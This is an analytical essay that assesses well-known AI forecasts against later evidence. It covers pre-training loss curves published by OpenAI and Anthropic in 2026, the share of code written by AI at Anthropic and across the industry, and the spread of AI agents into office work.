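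Both reasons are temporary. Bob McGrew wrote that "pre-training isn't dead" after he had left OpenAI, where he was chief research officer, so this was an informed opinion rather than a report of results. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pre-training computation than GPT-4.5.

Training time may also become a constraint. Since 2020 the length of the largest training runs has multiplied by about 1.4 each year, according to Epoch AI, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. A run of more than about nine months is probably a mistake, because a developer who started later would have better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects developers to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029, though they could still add more chips.

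### The loss curves of 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published something developers usually keep secret: the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives it as log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as L in the scaling law. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. (The typical value here is a geometric mean.)

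OpenAI measures this on its own private code because its staff know that code is not on the web. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes them explaining that if the test text resembles the training text, a change that only helps a model memorise will seem to make it more intelligent.

Most of the fall in pre-training loss after GPT-4 came in 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 despite coming almost three years later, and that the loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimated the change for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. They fitted two straight lines to the released models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that,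 roughly seven times as fast.

Some of this may come from how OpenAI measured it. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Thezvi doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. During the flat years, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also switched to a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a tokenizer produces fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so loss per token can rise even when the model hasn't got worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its chart understates the progress between those two models. But the switch came long before 2026, so it can't explain the recent fall.

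OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes a more mundane explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, solved the problem around March 2026 with a model called Spud, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits SemiAnalysis's claim that OpenAI kept building on GPT-4o for 18 months. Gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but considers it the default explanation until a better one appears. If it is right, the long pause that made Sutskever's forecast look so good was largely due to one company's engineering trouble and had little to do with the amount of text available.

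Anthropic's figures help here, because they come from a different company. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published them on 4 December in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but objects to using it as the basis for a limit on AI development, which was Pachocki's proposal. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists the values in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

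| Model | Date | Pre-training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026, it fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's progress sped up too, but by a factor of about 2.4 rather than seven. The last point is an internal model, a kind that Cotra and Denain left out of their fit.

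The two companies' levels are not comparable because they use different test text. Microsoft announced, in a statement quoted by thezvi, that its model MAI-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test with the same tokenizer, so its level can be compared with OpenAI's. The score is close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI is not the only developer whose pre-training has moved well past GPT-4.

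### How far lower loss made better models

A lower loss is useful only if it leads to a more capable model. Kaplan compared the two using AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 reports these values for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
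| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss hardly changed, so nearly all of that improvement came after pre-training. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's three Sonnet models all had the same loss, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Sutskever was therefore right about where progress in 2024 and 2025 would come from.

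In 2026 both the loss and the capability index improved, and it is harder to tell how much one drove the other. OpenAI reports that its models started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics once it upgraded to one with a loss of about 0.76. Thezvi accepts this account but does not infer that the lower loss led to the results, because almost any measure will correlate with mathematical ability when everything is improving. According to 机器之心, METR found that improvement in the capability index did not speed up as much as improvement in the loss. This could mean that the extra pre-training progress improved capabilities less than it appears to have, or that progress elsewhere slowed at the same time.

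Models with similar loss can also differ greatly in knowledge. On Magic's test of private code, DeepSeek's two V4 models scored 0.206 and 0.202 bits per byte, a gap of 2%, although the larger one was far better at factual recall. Loss on code is probably a poor measure of how many facts a model has learned.

### Less computation than expected

Around the time of Kaplan's post, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people tend to overestimate how much computation the company's models take. According to 机器之心, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations each, in many cases far less, and that some of these models advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* attributes the same figure to Kaplan. Both accounts trace the figure to Anthropic, and no outsider has confirmed it. The figure matters to regulators because some laws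 set their thresholds in training compute.

On the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed ten times that much in 2025. Kaplan thinks it needed less because better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. Developers don't have to put as much computation into a single run, he adds, but it is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research because they need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

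Runs of this size also don't test the limit that Sutskever described. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, 10²⁶ operations would be enough to train a 500-billion-parameter model on 33 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. A developer with that budget can manage with as much text as others already have. Anthropic may have made progress by using text better, without finding much more of it.

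### How the forecast did

Sutskever was right that the training recipe would change. In the year after his talk, developers got most of their gains from reinforcement learning, and GPT-5, the most anticipated model of 2025, was smaller than it would have been under the old recipe. In December 2024, his forecast was a good basis for planning the next twelve months.

Developers still pre-train their models, so those who took him to mean that pre-training itself was finished were wrong. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the loss fell faster in 2026 than in the years just before. Pre-training also still matters enough that Pachocki proposes developers agree not to push the loss below certain limits until they can monitor their models better, and that Anthropic said on 30 November it would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

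Sutskever forecast the end of pre-training "as we know it", which in 2024 meant training a bigger model on more text from the web with far more computation each time. Two years later Anthropic was advancing the frontier with runs of under 10²⁶ operations, which is a different way of making progress, though the stage is still called pre-training. His forecast can fairly be read as saying that the 2024 method would end, and this is a better reading than the one in the headlines. The forecast read this way fits OpenAI less well, because the company says investment in computing is one of the main reasons for its recent gains.

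The defence also makes the forecast much less informative. Developers change some part of the pre-training recipe every few months, so a forecast that pre-training "as we know it" would end, with no deadline and no stated size of change, was almost certain to come true. People paid attention because it seemed to rule out large further gains from pre-training. A version that could have failed is "no leading developer's pre-training loss will fall by more than 0.05 in any year before 2027". OpenAI's loss was falling at three times that rate by the end of 2026, according to METR's fit.

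It is still unclear whether the supply of text will eventually limit pre-training. The leading developers don't publish how much unused text they have or how much of their training data is synthetic. E, the floor in the scaling law, is also unknown for OpenAI's test. If it is 0.6, the company has removed 57% of the avoidable loss that remained at GPT-4, but only 29% if it is 0.3. Both percentages count the unreleased model whose loss 机器之心 puts at 0.732. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't say what they will be or when OpenAI will reach that loss.

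## The forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months

Sutskever's forecast had no number and no deadline. The best-known forecast about programming had both, and people still disagree about whether it came true.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this forecast on 10 March 2025, when an interviewer asked him how AI would affect jobs. He chose programming as his example because AI was making the most progress there. In the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he described a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

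The first claim is a forecast of what will happen by September 2025. The second only gives a possibility for March 2026, and a person can say "may" about something they consider unlikely. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) quoted the "may" correctly but left it out of the photo caption, which had Amodei claiming that AI would be writing all code in a year.

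Amodei said programmers would still have to decide what an application should do, how to design it, how it should fit with other code and whether it was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they had to do these parts, though he thought AI would eventually take those over too.

### What the forecast left open

Amodei said "the code" without saying whose. He could have meant code written at Anthropic, at similar companies, or anywhere.

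He also didn't say which code counts. Programmers merge some of their code into the shared codebase that their company ships, but they also write scripts that they run once and delete. Suppose an engineer merges 200 lines written by hand and 300 written by AI in one week, and also has the AI write 1,500 lines of throwaway scripts. AI then wrote 60% of the merged code but 90% of all the code.

He also didn't say how to count the code. Lines are easy to count, but 200 lines that determine how a payment system works may be worth more than 2,000 lines of routine tests. Nobody has a good way to measure AI's share of code by value, so companies report its share of lines or something similar.

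Finally, he gave no probability for his claims about code. In the same conversation, he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident in a much broader prediction, that within two to four years models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work a person can do on a computer.

### Greenblatt's grading after seven months

Amodei considered his forecast correct. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In a later conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported his claim without this qualification.

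Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research checked the claim a little over seven months after the forecast. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he took the forecast to cover only Anthropic's code, the scope most generous to Amodei. He counted mainly merged lines and left out code that models produce during their own training. Extra code that no one would have bothered to write without AI still counted if it was the kind employees write.

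Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 50% of Anthropic's merged code, with a minority of teams near 90%. If he included every script that had been at all useful, AI's share across the company was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, though this was hard to measure. As an outsider, he relied on Amodei's public statements and conversations with Anthropic employees. He concluded that the forecast had probably failed, but expected it to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it.

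ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* took the forecast to be about the whole industry and judged it more harshly at the six-month mark. The only figures it found for AI's share of code were Google's (more than 25%) and Microsoft's (20–30%). Both were several months old by then, but the shares would have had to at least triple to reach 90%.

### What the miss costs in bits

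Greenblatt also estimated how much this miss should count against a forecaster. "Three to six months" suggests that Amodei thought AI was about as likely to reach 90% of code before 4.5 months as after. From this, Greenblatt inferred that Amodei saw a roughly 65% chance of it happening within six months.

The logarithmic score is a standard way to grade a forecast given as a probability:

score = log₂(probability given to what actually happened)

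The score is zero for someone who was certain and right, and it becomes more negative the less probability a person gave to the actual outcome. The unit is the bit. Compare a forecaster who gave the event 65% with one who gave it 25%. The event didn't happen, so the first had given 35% to the actual outcome and the second 75%. Their scores are log₂(0.35), about −1.51, and log₂(0.75), about −0.42. The difference is

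log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits

Greenblatt didn't state his own probability, so the 25% is an example. But it fits his conclusion that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei.

One bit is a modest loss. The ratio inside the logarithm is about 2.1, so someone who at first thought the two forecasters equally likely to understand AI better should now favour the second at odds of about 2.1 to 1, a probability of 68%. If AI had written 90% of the code by September, the first forecaster would have been ahead by log₂(0.65 ÷ 0.25), about 1.4 bits.

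The result depends heavily on the probability that Greenblatt read into Amodei's words. A listener could easily take "We'll be there" to mean 90%, and at 90% the loss to the same rival would be 2.9 bits. The wording of the twelve-month claim makes its potential loss much smaller. If "may" meant 30% and the claim failed, it would lose only 0.1 bits to someone who had said 25%.

### The shares that companies report

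Companies have published many figures since then, and nearly all of them are higher.

| Company | Period | Share written by AI | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | late 2024 | over 25% | new code |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% | code in its repositories, on some projects |
| Google | autumn 2025 | 50% | new code |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 70–90% | code across the company |
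| Google | April 2026 | 75% | new code, approved by engineers |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | over 80% | merged lines |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | over 90% | "contributions" to its code |
| Yandex | November 2026 | 90% | new lines created with the help of AI |

Every figure in the table is self-reported. The later Google figures come from EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), and the figure for Yandex, the Russian technology company, comes from Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all sell AI tools for programmers, so high figures also help them advertise those tools.

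The January figure depends on who gives it. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, put the share of Anthropic's code written by AI at "pretty much 100%", while a company spokesperson told her it was between 70% and 90%.

Anthropic defined its May figure more carefully than the others. *When AI builds itself* explains in a footnote that the figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers this conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's work, and because some of the remaining lines were generated automatically by ordinary software rather than written by people. For example, if Claude wrote 84% of the lines, such software generated 7% and people wrote 9%, Claude's share of the lines written by either Claude or people would be just over 90%.

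The September figure comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

Another number in the prospectus makes the 90% harder to interpret. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that, the other 10% would be more than 4.5 times an engineer's whole output in 2024, when people still wrote nearly all the code. Engineers are surely not typing several times as much as before.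 If they typed as much as in 2024, Claude's share would be about 98%. So either the share is well above 90%, or the rest includes a lot of automatically generated code, or contributions aren't measured in lines.

The growth is also odd, because Anthropic had put the increase at 8 times for the second quarter. Output per engineer may have grown more than fivefold in one quarter, but part of the jump may come from a change in what was measured. The earlier figure describes code merged by the "typical" engineer, while the later one is an average of code contributed.

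### When the forecast came true, and for whom

If the forecast meant all useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts, it nearly came true on time. Greenblatt thought AI's share of that code in October 2025 was probably closer to 90% than 50%.

AI's share of merged code at Anthropic was about 50% a month after the deadline, over 80% in May 2026 and probably over 90% by September, 18 months after Amodei made the forecast. Greenblatt's range of 9 to 15 months was therefore either right or slightly too early, depending on how one treats the untraced and automatically generated lines in the May figure. By this measure, Amodei was wrong about the date by up to a year but right that the share would soon be very high.

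For the software industry as a whole, the forecast had still not come true by the end of November 2026. Nobody measures the industry's share directly, and the available substitutes disagree:

- A study in *Science*, which Nolan cites, found that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It came out in January 2026, and the share was lower in the other countries studied.
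- Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, asked programmers to estimate how much of their code AI had generated or "significantly assisted". The average was 42% for 2025, and NewsBreak's *AI-Generated Code Outpaces Developers' Ability to Verify It, Sonar Report Finds* gives 65% for the next edition.
- The software company BairesDev surveyed 705 developers in August 2026. Inc. Russia reports that 42% of them used AI to write at least half of their code, up from 12% a year earlier.
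- On GitHub, agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. (A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes.)

None of these figures is close to 90%, even though Sonar's figure includes code that AI only helped with. GitHub's figure could understate AI's share, because people also put AI-written code into pull requests they open themselves. It could also overstate AI's share of professional work, because GitHub includes hobby projects.

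The sceptics' numbers also went out of date quickly. In the same week as Amodei's talk, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that AI could write "more like 20-30%" of code. His figure was much closer than Amodei's 90% to the share across the industry in September 2025. But Krishna based it on how many tasks suit automation, which suggests a lasting limit, and Google reported twice that share within the year.

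GitHub's figure is also the best evidence in this section that the use of AI changes within months. Agents' share of pull requests more than doubled in half a year on a site that a large part of the world's programmers use. A forecaster who said in March 2026 that agents would start 40% of pull requests by that September would have been right. But the March 2025 forecast that AI would write 90% of everyone's code by September 2025 could have come true only if adoption had grown far faster than it has since.

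Amodei has since made a similar forecast. At Davos in January 2026, he said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, which puts the later deadline at January 2027. This claim is stronger, because it covers the work he had left to programmers in 2025, but it is no easier to grade. Anthropic's prospectus describes engineers who increasingly direct and review Claude's work. That could count as Claude doing "most" of the engineering, or it could fall short because Claude doesn't do the job from start to finish.

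### Why the change came in November 2025

Amodei's six months ended in September 2025. Many programmers say the real change came about two months later, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released its GPT-5.1 models.

Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, attributes the improvement in coding agents to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 using it to improve the code their models wrote, especially inside their own harnesses, Codex and Claude Code. In his words, the agents went from "often-work to mostly-work". They became reliable enough for everyday work, whereas previously a programmer had to spend much of the day fixing their mistakes.

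A small gain in reliability can turn an agent from a nuisance into a useful tool because an agent works in many steps. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, it finishes 36% of such tasks. At 99.5%, it finishes 78%. These figures are only illustrative, since real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes.

Benchmarks gave little warning. Willison's *10 posts tagged "november-2025-inflection"* records the scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real bugs in open-source software. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, scored 77.2%. On 19 November, days before Opus 4.5 came out, OpenAI's new GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took the lead with 77.9%, an improvement of 0.7 points in seven weeks.

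OpenAI had also trained that model to keep working on long tasks after it filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The model cuts its history down to the important parts and continues in a fresh window, as many times as the task requires. This is called compaction, and Claude Code already did something similar.

Fowler quotes Adam Tornhill, a programmer who remembers writing his last code by hand in late 2025. Fowler also gives a reason unrelated to the models themselves, which is that people who had been too busy with their jobs had time to try the models over the Christmas break. This may explain why Karpathy dates the change a month later than Willison does. Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

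These are the impressions of enthusiasts, and Willison's list collects posts that agree with him. But it includes Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic, who kept giving the new agents tasks that would have taken him months, and they completed them correctly. The dates also fit what happened at Anthropic, where Cherny stopped writing code by hand around late November and the company's share rose from about half in October to at least 70% in January.

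But the November agents were still weak at open-ended work. Anthropic has Claude judge whether its employees' coding sessions succeeded without correction from the employee. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate rose by 50 points in six months, from about 26% in November to 76% in May 2026, so much of the improvement came after the moment programmers remember.

### More code, and how much more output

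A high share of AI-written code doesn't show that programmers get much more done. Greenblatt guessed that even at 90%, Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Over the same Christmas break, for example, Willison had agents write a version of JavaScript that runs inside Python, then admitted that nobody needed it. He has since quietly retired many of his projects from those weeks.

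One reader of Greenblatt's post objected that well-run companies review code before merging it, so unless Anthropic's standards had collapsed, a 90% share of merged code should mean at least a fourfold gain. The disagreement is partly about whether the extra merged code is worth as much as the old code, which line counts don't measure.

The productivity gain also depends on how much of an engineer's time goes into writing code. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the week and AI reduces that to nothing. The same work then takes 60% of a week, so the engineer gets 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 times as much done. If checking the AI's code takes up an extra 10% of the old week, the gain falls to 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4 times. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the overall speedup. For an engineer to become four times as productive,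 AI would have to shorten the rest of the job as well.

Anthropic accepts that its eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When it polled 130 research employees in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because research by METR shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

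METR's randomised trial of July 2025 is the best-known evidence of this. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took about 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, before the November change, and tested only developers working on familiar code, so it is weak evidence of how much current agents help other programmers. But it is a good reason to distrust self-reported gains, including those in newer surveys.

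In the largest of these, a survey of 28,945 developers by the software company JetBrains, 76% of those who regularly used AI said they coded faster. IT之家's article on the survey, *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, adds that 58% spent more time reviewing AI output and 42% spent more time correcting or rewriting it.

Code review has become the slow part of software development at many companies. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers by LeadDev, a publisher for software teams, 45% called it the main obstacle to releasing software on time. 38% said AI had slowed review down, while 25% said AI had sped it up. Only 26% were confident that they understood AI-written code as well as they understood code written by a person.

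Anthropic ran into the same bottleneck and now has Claude check every proposed change before an engineer can merge it. When the company ran this check on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. Almost half of the respondents to LeadDev's survey also had agents check code that the agents had written. This saves time, but an agent that misunderstood a task when writing the code may misunderstand it again when checking.

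## The forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025

Amodei's forecast was about programming, where people can try a new tool in an afternoon. Two months earlier, in an essay dated 6 January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI had made a forecast about work in general. He wrote that 2025 "may" bring the first AI agents to "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" (Altman, 2025).

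By the autumn, people in the industry were calling 2025 "the year of agents". Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an October interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that "the decade of agents" was more accurate.

### What each forecast required

The words "may" and "first" make Altman's claim about agents joining the workforce hard to disprove, since one useful agent at one company would arguably be enough to make it true. His claim about changing the output of companies is much stronger, but he didn't say how many companies he meant or how large a change would be material.

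He narrowed the claim a little in later posts. In February he described a future software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years of experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days and with a lot of supervision. In the same post he predicted that people would mostly spend their time in 2025 as they had in 2024. In June he wrote that the year had already "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", but the only such work he mentioned was programming.

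The computer scientist Cal Newport recalls in *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, expected ChatGPT to start doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. These examples are more useful than Altman's sentence because anyone can check whether ChatGPT does them.

Karpathy set a far higher standard, comparing an agent to an employee or intern someone might hire. He used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex every day and found them impressive, but said nobody would give them an employee's job because "they just don't work". In his view, they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer well and didn't remember what people taught them. Fortune (2025) quotes his complaint that the industry was "trying to pretend like this is amazing".

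His figure of ten years came from intuition. He had watched people make predictions about AI for about 15 years, and thought the remaining problems were solvable but difficult. "If I just average it out," he said, "it just feels like a decade to me." He gave no range or probability.

At the end of 2024, Willison (2024) complained in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* that the word "agent" had no agreed meaning and that agents always seemed to be "coming soon". He had collected 211 definitions. Some people meant software that acts on a person's behalf, like a travel agent, while others meant a model that runs tools in a loop.

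Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before the interview with Karpathy came out. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) concluded that he and Karpathy were using different definitions of an agent. He wrote that coding agents that run tools in a loop had already arrived, but that agents that could replace a person "definitely" would not arrive in 2025. Altman and Karpathy could therefore both be right if the first useful agents came in 2025 and a dependable artificial employee came in 2035.

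### What people ask models to do

If agents were joining the workforce, the change should appear first among people who choose their own tools. Several companies keep records of what these people do.

The service OpenRouter passes users' requests to hundreds of models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mainly from November 2024 to November 2025. They didn't see the text itself, but a classifier had labelled about 0.25% of the prompts by topic, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. Programming's share of all tokens rose from roughly 11% in early 2025 to over 50% by November. The share from requests in which the model called a tool also rose.

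The date of the 11% figure is uncertain, because OpenRouter only started labelling topics consistently in May 2025. The rise was extremely fast whether it began in May (about 39 percentage points in six months) or in February (about 26 points per six months).

However, shares of tokens can exaggerate how much the mix of requests has changed, because programming prompts on OpenRouter were three to four times as long as general ones. At four times the length, programming would account for half of the tokens with only a fifth of the requests. Agents add to this effect because they usually send the history of a task back to the model at every step.

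The OpenRouter data show few signs of agents at work outside software. Among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, roleplay such as interactive fiction and games accounted for more than half of the tokens. Requests about finance and law were scattered across many small uses, which Aubakirova and colleagues think may reflect a lack of products designed for those fields. OpenRouter's users are disproportionately developers, so its records are a poor guide to how office workers use AI.

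OpenRouter's traffic has since grown to about 250 trillion tokens a month in 2026, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. At that rate, OpenRouter processes as many tokens in less than two weeks as the whole 2025 study covered. But the total doesn't show whether people are using models for new kinds of work.

ChatGPT has a much broader public. OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* used automated classifiers on a sample of messages from consumer accounts. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages related to work fell from 47% to 27%, or about 10 points per six months. Total use grew so quickly that the number of work messages still rose. But during the first half of the year of Altman's forecast, a growing share of the use of the world's most popular chatbot was personal. The study left out business accounts, which one might expect to be used more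 for work.

Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to measuring delegation. It classes a conversation as "automated" if the user hands Claude a task to complete and "augmented" if the two work on it together. Anthropic (2026) reported that 52% of conversations on its chat site, Claude.ai, were augmented in November 2025 and 45% were automated. The augmented share had risen by 5 points since August, and the automated share had fallen by 4. PPC Land gives an augmented share of 53% for February 2026. So people on the site delegated slightly less in February than they had in August.

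This is weak evidence against agents, because the people most inclined to delegate were leaving the chat site. The Decoder notes that coding was shifting from the site to Anthropic's API, which other software uses to reach the company's models, and where Claude Code made up a growing share. Delegation can therefore fall on the chat site even as it rises among Anthropic's customers as a whole.

The same February data show use spreading to other tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of use on Claude.ai, down from 24% three months earlier, although coding was still the largest category at 35%.

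By the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that chat transcripts no longer captured how people used its models, because sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks for agents. It replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling and began reporting on chat together with Cowork, its agent for office work. These changes make the Index more useful, but they also mean that the June figures can't be used to extend the trend from February.

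The best evidence of agents working outside software comes from Claude Cowork. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* describes an Anthropic analysis of 1.2 million sessions from 11 to 31 May 2026, at more than 600,000 organisations. Business operations made up 33.4% of sessions, various kinds of writing 16.4%, and software development 8.7%. People asked the agent to turn scattered updates into one report, reconcile spreadsheets, write checklists for new employees and prepare slides.

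These figures show that agents had reached many offices within five months of Altman's deadline, but not how much work the agents did there. The sample contains only about two sessions per organisation, and Anthropic published percentages rather than totals. It also capped the number of sessions it sampled each hour, so busy periods are underrepresented. Anthropic calls these tasks "the work around the work", which suggests that Cowork mostly does small parts of many people's jobs.

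### Firms and occupations

An employee can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, but a firm usually has to decide to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a sample of about 1.2 million businesses about AI use. Until late 2025, it asked whether they had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, or about 1.6 percentage points every six months.

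In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the reported share rose by more than half. Most of that rise came from the new wording, so a forecaster who joined the two series would greatly overestimate how much adoption grew that month.

The Census question also covers any kind of AI, including an ordinary chatbot. The consultancy McKinsey asked specifically about agents in *The State of AI in 2025*, its survey of nearly 2,000 people in mid-2025. Of the respondents, 23% said their organisation was scaling up an agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% said theirs was experimenting with one. But in any single function, such as finance or human resources, no more than 10% reported scaling up. The respondents aren't a random sample of firms, and each decided what "scaling" meant. Even so, the survey suggests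 that halfway through 2025 most firms with agents were trying them out or using them in one part of the business.

| Measure | Period | Change | Points per six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming's share of tokens on OpenRouter | early 2025 to November 2025 | 11% to over 50% | +26 to +39 |
| Work's share of ChatGPT messages | June 2024 to June 2025 | 47% to 27% | −10 |
| Augmented share of Claude.ai conversations | August 2025 to February 2026 | 47% to 53% | +6 |
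| US businesses using AI (old Census question) | autumn 2023 to August 2025 | 3.7% to 9.7% | +1.6 |

Only the last row measures adoption. The other rows show how existing users divide their use of AI, which can change much faster because nobody new has to adopt it. "Use is changing within months" may therefore be true of the first row but quite misleading about the last.

Whole occupations change even more slowly. In April 2026 Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users and linked about 9,700 responses to the respondents' usage records. People in computer and mathematical occupations made up roughly 30% of respondents, about the same as their share of Claude use, but only 4% of US employment. Use was still heavily concentrated in a small part of the workforce more than a year after Altman's forecast.

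The respondents expected this to change quickly. Nearly six in ten thought AI would be able to do a larger share of their tasks in twelve months, and over a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of them. They regularly use one company's product, so they may be more optimistic than other workers. They were also estimating what AI would be able to do, and their employers may take much longer to let it do those tasks.

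### Use that the surveys miss

One objection is that official surveys understate the change because employees use AI without telling anyone. The person who fills out the survey for a firm may not know that half the sales team has ChatGPT open all day.

The Census Bureau's change of wording supports this objection. The broader question raised the share by more than half at once, so the old question must have missed a lot of existing use. Anthropic's logs also support it. Only about 35% of weekday chat and Cowork conversations are personal, so most are for work or coursework, whether or not an employer knows about them.

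The share of firms that use AI can also understate the share of workers at those firms. Suppose one firm with 1,000 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each don't. Only 10% of the firms use AI, but 92% of the workers are at a firm that does.

But the objection is stronger for AI in general than for agents. AI companies' logs include use that employees don't report in surveys, so if large numbers of employees had secretly delegated work to agents in 2025, the logs should show more delegation. On ChatGPT the share of messages about work was falling, and on Claude.ai people were collaborating slightly more and delegating slightly less. Delegation through Claude Code did grow, but Claude Code is mainly a tool for programmers. The hidden use in 2025 therefore seems to have been mostly people asking a chatbot for help.

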